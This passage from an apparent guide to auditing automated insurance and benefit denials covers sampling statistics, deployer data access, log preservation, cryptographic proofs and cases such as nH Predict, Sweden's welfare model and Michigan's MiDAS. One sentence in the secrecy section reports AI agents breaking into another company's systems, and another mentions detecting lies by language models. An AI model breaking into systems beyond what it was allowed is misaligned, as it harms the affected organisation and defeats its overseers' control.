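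Testing many groups makes it more likely that an audit will report a gap that isn't real. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. A deployer can fairly object if the auditor publishes only that result. The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, but this makes real gaps harder to detect. With 680 denials per group, the chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% drops from 80% to about 41%, and restoring it takes nearly 1,300 denials per group. It is usually better to name one or two main comparisons in advance and label the others exploratory.

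In very large datasets, almost any difference is statistically significant, so DWP also looked at the size of each ratio. The question is then how much inequality is acceptable, which a significance test can't determine.

### Choices to fix in writing

The auditor should lodge a plan with a regulator or a public register before receiving any results. For the invented insurer that wrongly denied older people's claims four times as often, it might read:

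1. The main measure is the false denial rate of people aged 60 or over compared with that of people under 60. The auditor will also publish the error share of denials and the counts behind both.
2. The audit covers every decision made last year, at whatever score cutoff the insurer was using that day.
3. Two reviewers will reread 680 denials from each age group, and 300 approved claims from each to estimate how many claims were valid.
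4. A gap is serious if one group's false denial rate is at least 1.25 times the other's or at least 2 percentage points higher.
5. The auditor will adjust for the type of treatment and nothing else, and will publish the unadjusted figures too.
6. An outside team will survey a random sample of claimants about race and disability. The auditor will publish a range that allows for people who don't answer.
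7. If the margin of error leaves room for both no gap and a serious one, the auditor will call the result inconclusive.

The auditor may still find a good reason to depart from the plan, such as discovering that the insurer recorded thousands of birth dates wrongly. In that case, the auditor should publish the results of the original and new methods side by side, with the date of the change and the name of whoever asked for it.

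## Getting the deployer's data and checking that it is complete

An auditor with a written plan still has to obtain records of the denials, and usually only the deployer has all of them. The data it provides determines which questions the auditor can answer, and any omission, deliberate or not, can change the result.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
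|---|---|---|
| **Published totals** | How often the deployer denies each group's claims, if it breaks the totals down | Which denials were wrong |
| **Outputs for test cases** | Whether the model treats two claims differently when only the claimant's age differs | How often such cases occur, and what staff do with the output |
| **Individual case files** | The error share of denials and, with approved claims, each group's false denial rate | Why the system made the errors |
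| **The model and its logs** | Which version ran, what it recommended and what the reviewer saw | Whether a denial was wrong, unless the auditor also has the file |

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong usually starts with only the system's inputs and outputs, and needs the model owner's cooperation to see more. The deployer may not have everything the auditor needs. For example, an insurer that licenses its claims tool typically has the logs, settings and instructions given to the model, but not the model itself, so the auditor may need a separate agreement with the vendor.

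Totals can be strong evidence if they are detailed enough. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud model for childcare benefit using only tables that compared the model's predictions with the outcomes for each group. The results served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. But such tables don't reveal any false denials that the deployer has recorded as correct.

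Case files avoid that problem, but a small sample of them can show a gap in the wrong direction. Zaccour and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending and gave simulated auditors random samples of its results. The model flagged Black people more often than white people, by about 7 percentage points, but the gap was reversed in a quarter of the samples of 500 people and more than a tenth of the samples of 1,000. Removing minor fields from the data made little difference, but removing one important field could mislead an auditor who had to rerun the model on the remaining fields, so the auditor should decide which fields are unnecessary.

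The audit report should claim only what the auditor's access can support. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies the distinction in professional auditing standards between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, under which an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. An auditor who saw only totals can say that the totals revealed no problem, which is a much weaker claim than that the denials were sound.

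### How much access is enough

Auditors tend to ask for access to the model's inner workings, which companies tend to refuse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power to test how much access helps compared with the other two.

In one test the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

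The result reversed when the auditor had to detect whether a reported answer was really the model's answer to that query. With outputs alone, the auditor did no better than chance however many queries it made. Also giving it the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised its average to roughly 0.7, which is still unreliable on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Both tests used simulated models with five inputs each, far simpler than a real claims system. Internal access also gave better results in a third test, on detecting lies by four large language models, but detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor shouldn't assume that a method that detects one kind of fault will detect others.

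None of the tests required anyone to judge whether a decision was right, which is the expensive part of auditing denials. If the deployer offers a choice, 1,000 more case files will usually help the auditor more than the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Access to the live system and its logs matters more when the auditor doubts that the records show what happened.

### Checking the list of denials

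The auditor should draw the sample, but that isn't enough if the deployer supplies the list it is drawn from. In the inspector general's 2022 study, the sample could not include any denial that an insurer left off its list.

An easy way to check that the deployer's list of denials is complete is to compare it with a total the deployer has already filed with a regulator. Suppose a deployer supplies 9,400 denials and reviewers find that 940 of them, or 10%, were wrong. If its filings show 10,000 denials, 600 are missing from the list, and the 10% error rate doesn't account for them.

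- If all 600 were correct, the error share is 940 ÷ 10,000 = 9.4%
- If all 600 were wrong, the error share is 1,540 ÷ 10,000 = 15.4%

The true share lies between the two. If the 10% comes from a random sample of 400 instead of all 9,400, the margin of error widens the range to about 6.6–18.2%.

Missing records can distort a comparison between groups much more than they distort the overall error rate. Say 2,000 of the 10,000 denials went to people aged 60 or over, and 500 of the 600 missing ones are theirs. Even if reviewers find that 10% of the supplied denials were wrong in both age groups, the older group's true error rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 32.5%, while the younger group's must be between 9.9% and 11.1%. The auditor should therefore reconcile the totals overall and for each group, month and type of treatment.

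The difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, one system may count a request when it arrives and another when staff decide it, or a contractor may keep some of the records. The deployer should explain the difference case by case. If 450 of the missing denials are duplicates in the filing, there were only 9,550 real denials, and the range narrows to 9.8–11.4%. The auditor should then try to obtain the other 150, or at least a random sample of them.

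Filings come from the deployer too, so agreement between the two totals doesn't prove that both are complete. An auditor could collect 200 denial letters from hospitals and claimants, who have their own copies, and look for each one in the deployer's list. If 12 are absent, about 6% of denials may be missing. If none is absent, the missing share is probably below 1.5%, provided the letters are typical of all denials. They may not be, because hospitals keep better records of expensive cases and have a stake in the result.

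The second copy can also settle disputes about what a file contained. If an insurer says it refused a scan because the doctor's notes were missing, the doctor's system may show that the notes arrived two days before the decision.

### Preserving the logs and checking again

Many systems delete logs routinely, so the auditor should ask the deployer to suspend deletion before discussing anything else. The logs should record the model version, its inputs and output, the cutoff in force, what the reviewer saw and when the reviewer decided. For a tool based on a language model, the logs should also include its instructions and any documents it retrieved. Each day, the deployer can give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the logs, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Any later change to the file would change the code, although it can't show whether the original entries were accurate.

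Systems also change after an audit even when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) lists model updates, new settings, new sources of information and new business rules as reasons to keep checking. A finite audit can't guarantee how a system will behave afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing* that a larger audit reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

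Unannounced rechecks, like those in Gujarat, can be much smaller than the main audit. Suppose an audit found that 10% of denials were wrong, and the regulator later has experts reread 100 random recent denials. If 16 or more wrong denials trigger a new audit, the recheck will catch a rise to 20% about 87% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if the rate is still 10%. The contract or the law has to give the regulator the right to recheck in advance, because a deployer that has just passed an audit has little reason to agree to another.

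### Using evidence the deployer doesn't control

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider an auditor who can query a system only through an interface that the deployer provides. They prove that the auditor can't tell from this interface alone whether its answers match those the public receives. In their audit design, the auditor therefore compares some of the interface's answers with data from a second source, such as decisions that claimants have shared.

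The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the deployer were honest. The researchers tested the design on American census data, guessing people's sex from their names with 94.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, an honest deployer would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and 13 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for these comparisons, it detected altered answers 70% of the time.

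A significant mismatch is evidence that the interface doesn't represent the live system, though it doesn't prove intent. The method assumes that the second source is genuine and that the auditor estimates the normal mismatch rate without the deployer's help. The formal version is still at the research stage, but researchers have made simpler comparisons in practice. One found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public site during the 2024 European elections.

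*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, in which the auditor collects cases with known right answers, keeps them private and checks how often the system's answers differ. To audit claim denials, an independent panel could decide a few hundred claims obtained directly from doctors. Too many wrong answers from the system would suggest that the auditor isn't seeing the real system, or that it is worse than the deployer claims.

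This design assumes that the known answers are right and that the deployer hasn't seen the cases. It also works best when good models rarely disagree with the known answers. The researchers tested it only in simulations, using employment records and photographs. In one of four tests, a large enough set of cases exposed any hidden unfairness, but in the other three, some could go undetected even with thousands of cases. Medical denials probably resemble those three, since qualified doctors often disagree about them.

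### Proving which model made the decision

Trusted hardware can tie an audit to a particular model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model and the auditor's tests run inside a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read. The chip signs a report containing fingerprints of the model and the test code. People who use the system later can check that its model has the same fingerprint.

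*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes similar hardware for decisions on grant applications, which are fairly similar to benefit claims. Intel, AMD and ARM already offer the underlying technology, but the audit designs are still proposals. Anyone relying on the technology has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an outsider must check that the approved fingerprint belongs to the model the auditor tested.

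A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The deployer commits to a model by publishing a code that fixes it without revealing it, then proves mathematically that this model produced a given output. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends this method to bias audits, so that a deployer can prove that its decisions for real customers came from the committed model and that the gap between two groups stayed below a set limit. Customers must register their queries, and the data must record each person's group. The system adds about 0.23 seconds to each customer's query, and the later audit takes under ten seconds per query even for a model with 42.5 million parameters.

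A valid proof can still be about the wrong measure. For example, the invented insurer that wrongly denied older people's claims four times as often could prove that its approval rates for the two age groups differed by no more than 5 percentage points. The proof also wouldn't show whether the file was complete or what the human reviewer did with the model's advice.

Cost limits the use of these proofs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) reported audits costing $108 and $8,456. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues conclude that full proofs make most sense when an auditor requests them for particular decisions, while hardware or random sampling is cheaper for a constant stream of decisions. So an insurer could prove which model handled each of 400 sampled denials, rather than doing so for every claim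 it received.

Cryptographic audits were still awaiting adoption in 2025, according to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues. The technology is improving. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a response came from the model a provider had committed to, and says it could be used in consumer products and compliance checks. An auditor of denials who needs results this year will get more from filings and hospital records.

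### Reasons for secrecy

Outsiders can audit claims files, as the inspector general did, even though deployers are right that the files contain sensitive information. An auditor can remove names from the files, have reviewers work on secure computers and forbid anyone to take copies.

Differential privacy protects individuals in published totals by adding random noise to each count. Zaccour and colleagues found that comparisons between groups stayed reliable in a sample of 1,000 when the noise changed each count by about 2 on average. In samples above 5,000, noise averaging about 20 was acceptable. But they found that removing or disguising data in individual records could seriously mislead an auditor. It is therefore safer to let a few trusted reviewers see full records and publish noisy totals than to give everyone records with important details missing.

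Companies also fear losing trade secrets, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even query access can help a competitor copy a model. A confidentiality agreement, supervised access on the deployer's premises or one of the technical proofs can reduce that risk. Auditors can also examine denials without access to the model's weights, unless the evidence points to a fault inside the model.

But an agreement can restrict an audit too much. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, the only outside investigation lasted six days and covered seven questions agreed in advance. The three investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A better agreement would list the few kinds of information the deployer may withhold from publication and let someone independent settle disputes.

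The fraud argument for secrecy is strongest for a model's exact inputs and cutoffs, which could help people avoid detection. It is weaker for the share of honest people flagged in each age group, and DWP published ratios of that general kind after withholding them for years. An appointed auditor can inspect the sensitive details in private and publish the error rates, delaying publication if the deployer shows that immediate release would do harm. The public then has to trust the auditor, as it does with the Independent Monitoring Authority's classified evidence, so a second body should be able to inspect the same material.

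If the deployer still refuses, the auditor should publish what it asked for and the deployer's reason for refusing, and widen the range of possible error shares to account for the missing data. Regulators and courts can sometimes compel disclosure. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that American insurance regulators are bringing AI governance into their examinations, where they could request the case files along with the policies.

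## What lawsuits and investigations by outsiders have achieved

When a deployer refuses access and no regulator steps in, outsiders can sue, ask another public body for the same data, or collect evidence from the people affected. These adversarial audits have revealed facts that deployers kept private, but they are slow and have rarely shown how many denials were wrong.

| Case | Evidence obtained | Time needed | What it established | What followed |
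|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nH Predict** (US) | Internal documents, mostly not public | Almost 28 months from the lawsuit to the main disclosure order | How the company says it uses the tool | Two of seven claims continue |
| **State Farm** (US) | A survey of about 800 customers | Done before the lawsuit | Black customers reported more obstacles | A judge let part of the case proceed |
| **Parental benefits** (Sweden) | Outcomes of 6,129 investigations | Three years of requests | The model wrongly flagged women more often than men | The agency defended its models |

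### The nH Predict lawsuit

The suit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care, began in November 2023, after an investigation by the health news site STAT. STAT reported that staff had a goal, according to internal documents, of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected (Hilton, 2025, *Minnesota judge*).

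The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that software replaced doctors, that staff who departed from its projections risked being fired, and that UnitedHealth Group knew more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies all of this and adds that the reversal figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The company admits that it stopped covering Lokken's care. No court has ruled on the disputed points.

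UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim kept two claims, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. He dismissed the other five, including insurance bad faith and violations of state rules on insurers' conduct, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these insurers decide claims.

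The surviving claims rest on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The court will therefore not decide whether the denials were reasonable. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software replaced the doctors, even if every denial was right, but could lose if doctors wrongly denied care without using software.

Tunheim also let the plaintiffs sue without finishing Medicare's four levels of appeal. At this stage of the case, he had to assume that their factual account was true. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last level, so hardly anyone could finish. The company denies this. An auditor can allow for the possibility by grouping all the denials from one patient's stay. Otherwise, a patient who wins two appeals and gives up after a third denial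 would be counted as two corrected errors and one accepted denial.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

After that ruling, UnitedHealth asked to split disclosure into two stages. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. She understood the first stage to cover only the eight named plaintiffs, a description the company disputes. She noted in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) that UnitedHealth had resisted disclosure since the start of the case. Eight patients whom lawyers chose for a lawsuit couldn't have shown how the company treats its other members.

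The main order came in March 2026. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Elkins divided the requests roughly as follows:

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth can keep back |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, and who they were | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Savings on post-acute care that the company projected when it bought naviHealth, the tool's developer | General figures on revenue and profit |
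| Pay, appraisal and disciplinary records of staff who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth staff |
| The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
| Policies for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use the tool |
| Contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | The same details for all other patients |

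The items on savings and staff incentives bear directly on the conflict of interest, and auditors seldom see them. The order is less useful for counting false denials. Elkins refused a request for documents on whether nH Predict complied with accepted medical standards, calling it too broad. UnitedHealth has separately agreed to supply claims data and a sample of members' records. Experts could reread those records, but the sample's value depends on who selects it.

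The order doesn't specify how to choose the 300 patients. If UnitedHealth chooses them, it could pick cases in which a doctor's involvement is well documented. From a random sample, the plaintiffs could estimate how often staff relied on the tool. If they found that it influenced 60 of the 300 decisions, or 20%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*, reports that UnitedHealth had reviewed more than 40,000 documents by early April and produced over 60,000 pages. It asked for an extra month, saying some records were nearly nine years old. Those pages went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public can read only what the parties file openly in court.

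### Whether doctors or software decide

The fullest public account of the tool so far is UnitedHealth Group's own *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which cites declarations by company staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians. According to the company, only these doctors deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

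The coordinators do use the tool, which also estimates what help a patient will need after leaving the facility. They consult it when they set the date of the next review. At that review, they either extend the stay or refer the case to a doctor. UnitedHealth stresses that the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule.

Even so, a tool that affects the timing of reviews can affect denials without making any. Suppose each review wrongly ends coverage for 2% of the patients who still qualify. A patient's risk of wrongly losing coverage would then be 2% with one review and almost 8% with four (1 − 0.98⁴). A doctor would have signed each of these denials, so the company could be describing its process accurately even if the tool caused some of them.

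Comparing the projected discharge date with the day coverage ended is a weak test of whether staff followed the tool, because the dates would also match if its predictions were good. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, the same month it handed the reviews to naviHealth, so comparing denial rates before and after that month can't separate the tool's effect from the contractor's.

According to the company's memorandum, coordinators stopped using nH Predict in May 2023 for requests to enter a facility, but kept using it to schedule reviews of patients already there. NaviHealth handled both the requests and the reviews throughout. This allows a better test of the tool's effect. If denials of new requests fell that summer while denials of continued stays didn't, dropping the tool would be a likely cause. Medicare tightened its rules in January 2024, so only about seven months of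 data would be easy to interpret.

### Where the case stands

The plaintiffs' main method of calculating damages also doesn't require determining which denials were wrong. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid for a review by doctors, received something worth less, and so overpaid for their insurance. An economist can estimate that difference without reviewing medical records. As an alternative, the plaintiffs have proposed compensation for the breaches themselves.

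UnitedHealth responded with a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally can't second-guess a price that a company has filed with its regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it came more than a year after the deadline. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, Elkins allowed the defence anyway and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit their expert evidence.

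Georgetown Law's list of the main filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no trial and no decision on whether the nH Predict plaintiffs can represent other members. They could find that decision hard to win, since they want to represent people who lost benefits because of the tool and need a dependable way to tell those denials from the rest. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) describes an unrelated case in the same court, in which an expert used claims data to infer which patients belonged to the group and the judge found the method too unreliable.

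The case has moved slowly, and estates have replaced three of the named plaintiffs since the February 2025 ruling. One was William Hull, whose executors asked in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to continue the case. In June 2026 the federal inspector general, an appointed auditor, reported UnitedHealth's reversal rate for appealed nursing home requests, a figure the lawsuit has not yet made public.

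Two other large insurers, Humana and Cigna, face similar suits, and Potter described both as still active in late September 2026. Humana also used nH Predict, and its members have sued on nearly identical facts. Cigna's case concerns PxDx, a system that the plaintiffs say let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is right, a doctor's signature on a denial is weak evidence that a doctor considered the claim. The allegation should be fairly easy to check, since timestamps would show how long each decision took.

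### A survey in place of company data

Outsiders can gather some evidence before a company discloses anything. In Huskey v. State Farm, filed in December 2022, Black homeowners in Illinois alleged that the insurer's automated screening of claims for fraud subjects Black customers to more scrutiny. They relied on a YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork, and 20% more likely to report at least three exchanges with the company over a claim.

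The survey is useful because State Farm had no control over it. But with 151 Black respondents, any percentage for that group has a margin of error of up to 8 points. People may also misremember a claim, and those who felt badly treated may remember the trouble better. The two groups may have had different kinds of damage, and an insurer can reasonably ask more questions about an old roof than about a burst pipe. Above all, extra paperwork isn't a false denial, and a customer can't tell whether software or an employee asked for it.

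In September 2023 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. The ruling meant the allegations were plausible enough to justify seeking the company's records, and a survey of this size is good evidence for that purpose. The plaintiffs would need the claim files, matched by type and amount of damage, to show that the software treats equally valid claims differently.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

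Freedom of information law can be quicker than a lawsuit over denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation used it to get its first records on WISeR within months, and in Britain it eventually led to the release of DWP's fairness analysis. In Sweden it failed for three years. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes in *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* how it and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet tried to examine the models that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses to pick benefit applicants for investigation. The agency refused to reveal how many people its models had flagged. As a test, the reporters asked for figures it had already published in its annual reports, and the agency replied that they were confidential.

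The reporters then found a 2018 report in which the agency's supervisory body had concluded that one model did not treat people equally. The agency had refused to release the data behind the report, but the supervisory body provided it when the reporters asked.

The model scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each had found a mistake in the application. The model had chosen 5,082 of the people investigated. The audit was possible because the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

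Lighthouse tested the model against six definitions of fairness. The table gives the results for three of the measures, each as a ratio to the comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | How often the model chose them | How often it chose people who had made no mistake | How often its choices proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | Men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| **Foreign background** | Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
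| **No degree** | Degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| **Below-median income** | Above-median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

For the last three groups, the measures conflict as described earlier, and the agency could defend its model by pointing to the last column. It has no such defence for women, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often and was wrong about them more often.

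Some of these ratios depend on an estimate, because the dataset covered only people under investigation. Lighthouse inferred the make-up of all 977,730 applicants from the random group, which was 44% men. That group had 1,047 people, so the share has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Even at the end of that range least favourable to the finding, the model chose women about 1.3 times as often as men. The absolute risk of being chosen was low, at about 5 in every 1,000 applicants (5,082 in total).

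The data had other limits. They were about seven years old, and the agency refused to supply newer figures, so the model may have improved or got worse since. Lighthouse received a separate table for each characteristic and couldn't combine them to examine, say, women with a foreign background. It also had no access to the model, so it couldn't explain the disparities. In its earlier investigations in France and the Netherlands, Lighthouse obtained working code but no record of whether the people flagged had done anything wrong, so it could study how a model scored people but not how often it was mistaken.

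### How the agency tested itself

Lighthouse also obtained the agency's own procedure for checking equal treatment. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model chose. The group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Only if a group fails does the agency go on to compare its share of the people chosen with its share of the mistakes found. If that gap is more than 10 points, the matter goes to the legal department, which can still approve the model.

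These limits are very loose. If women made up half of the applicants, they could make up almost 80% of the people chosen without failing the first step. Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only the education result failed the first, and everything passed the second, so the thresholds the agency had chosen for its own audit would have let it keep the model unchanged.

The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage because an investigator always makes the final decision. It also argued that its models find more errors than random checks do. When the reporters asked why it had an equal treatment procedure if selection did no harm, it said only that having one was "appropriate". It confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not release any results.

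The agency defended much of this secrecy by pointing to fraud, which it estimates at 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year for this benefit alone. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the error was deliberate. Caseworkers checked a random sample of applications for wrongly paid days, without asking whether the parent had meant to cheat, and the agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud. That cutoff classifies nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent, while a cutoff of four days lowers the share to about 6%. The agency wouldn't explain why it chose two days.

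### The outsiders' own biases

Plaintiffs want compensation, their lawyers usually want a share of it, and campaigners and reporters want a story that people will notice. All of them may therefore look harder for false denials than for evidence that clears the deployer, just as the deployer may look harder for evidence that clears it.

Lawsuits also rarely involve typical cases. Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth, lost coverage after ten days in a nursing facility. According to Hilton's account of the lawsuit, she went home because she couldn't afford to stay, fell three days later and soon afterwards had a severe brain bleed. If the account is accurate, the denial deserves careful review. But the outcome doesn't prove that the denial was wrong, and lawyers have little reason to choose a plaintiff who went home and recovered.

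As people repeat allegations, they also begin to treat them as facts. Potter wrote the September article partly to explain that the "90% error rate", which social media posts were presenting as breaking news, is the plaintiffs' figure. Yet in the same article Potter states as fact that an algorithm decided when Lokken's rehabilitation should end, which is the point in dispute.

Running many tests also makes a chance finding more likely, and Lighthouse applied six definitions of fairness to four characteristics. But its larger ratios are hard to explain by chance, and it reported results that favoured the agency, such as the model's better accuracy for people with a foreign background. Lighthouse sent information requests in nine countries, so judging how common such bias is would also require knowing about any models that passed.

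Several safeguards helped in the Swedish case. Lighthouse published its data and calculations, so anyone, including the agency, could check them for mistakes. Eight outside specialists reviewed parts of the work, although one worked for Amnesty International, which campaigns on the subject. The reporters also exchanged hundreds of emails with the agency and published its replies. A right of reply is most useful when the deployer receives the full method early enough to test it. If an agency that holds all the records then disputes none of the figures, that is some evidence that they are right.

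Lawsuits have stricter safeguards, since each side can question the other's experts and challenge their methods. But many American cases end in a settlement, and the documents may then stay confidential. Experts may also read the same files and reach conclusions that favour the side that hired them, as the forensic psychologists did when they thought they were working for the prosecution or the defence.

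American federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. In the nH Predict case, such an expert could re-review a random sample of the denials, and the two sides could share the cost. The remaining contract claims may not require such a review, but it would answer the question patients have been asking since 2023.

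## Public audits of benefits systems and what was corrected afterwards

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed most of them. Because benefits agencies spend public money, state auditors, ombudsmen and public inquiries can examine them in ways that private insurers rarely face. Even so, people usually waited years for a correction.

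| Case | Who did the audit | What they checked | Delay | What claimants received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan unemployment fraud** | The agency, after two audits by the state's Auditor General | 62,784 unappealed fraud findings | Almost four years from the first accusations to the end of the review | $20.8 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement |
| **Dutch student grants** | Algorithm Audit, at the agency's request | Whom the agency selected for home checks | About 12 years from the first risk scores to compensation | €61 million for more than 10,000 students |
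| **Amsterdam welfare pilot** | The city, with outside advisers | Wrong flags in each group | About eight months from launch to the decision to stop | No payments, but the city dropped the model |
| **Robodebt** (Australia) | A royal commission appointed by the national government | How an unlawful scheme began and survived | About eight years from the start to the final report | Refunds and two settlements, all through the courts |
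| **Welfare penalties** (Australia) | Deloitte, hired by the department, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman | Whether the system followed the law | Over three years from a change in the law to the published findings | A pause on cancelled payments |

### How Michigan accused 40,000 people

The Michigan case began with an audit that looked for the opposite error, missed overpayments and fraud. *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (Michigan Public, 2011) reported that the Auditor General, who examines state agencies for the legislature, put the cost of these misses at $260 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) adds that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years and owed the federal government $3.8 billion. These problems gave the agency strong reasons to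 find more fraud.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on a $47 million computer system called MiDAS. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. MiDAS searched up to six years of records for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in. If claimants didn't answer, the system determined that they had committed fraud, without any human involvement.

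Claimants who answered the form also risked a fraud finding. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the Auditor General's description of the form, which asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. Someone who answered "no" to the first question and ticked a box about needing the money could still be found to have committed fraud.

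Many of the mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would average the wages to $462 a week and treat the person as having worked throughout and lied about it.

A claimant found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefits with interest and a penalty of up to 400%. An agency with this power could therefore collect $5,000 by falsely finding a $1,000 overpayment to be fraud. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* describes a disabled veteran who received $8,946 in benefits and was charged $43,846 in penalties.

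Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund holding penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature, which oversaw the agency, had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget, so it, too, had a stake in the penalties. The fund also held penalties from people who had cheated, so its growth doesn't measure what the state earned from false accusations.

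### What the early audits missed

Two advocates for claimants warned the US Department of Labor in May 2015 that fraud cases in 2014 had risen to more than five times their usual number, while claims for benefits were at a forty-year low. The benefits agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press.

The Auditor General published two relevant audits the following year. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. The remaining 92% included cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, as well as complete reversals.

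For the second audit, the Auditor General's staff sampled 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings issued between October 2013 and March 2015. In 46 of them, the claimant had not replied and the agency could have tried harder to make contact, though the auditors concluded that its attempts had met state and federal requirements. In the passages Gerdes reproduces, they criticise the questions, the missing explanations and the weak evidence, but don't estimate how many of the findings were wrong. Although an appointed auditor with access to the files had examined the procedure, someone still had to reread the individual decisions.

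### The review behind the 93% figure
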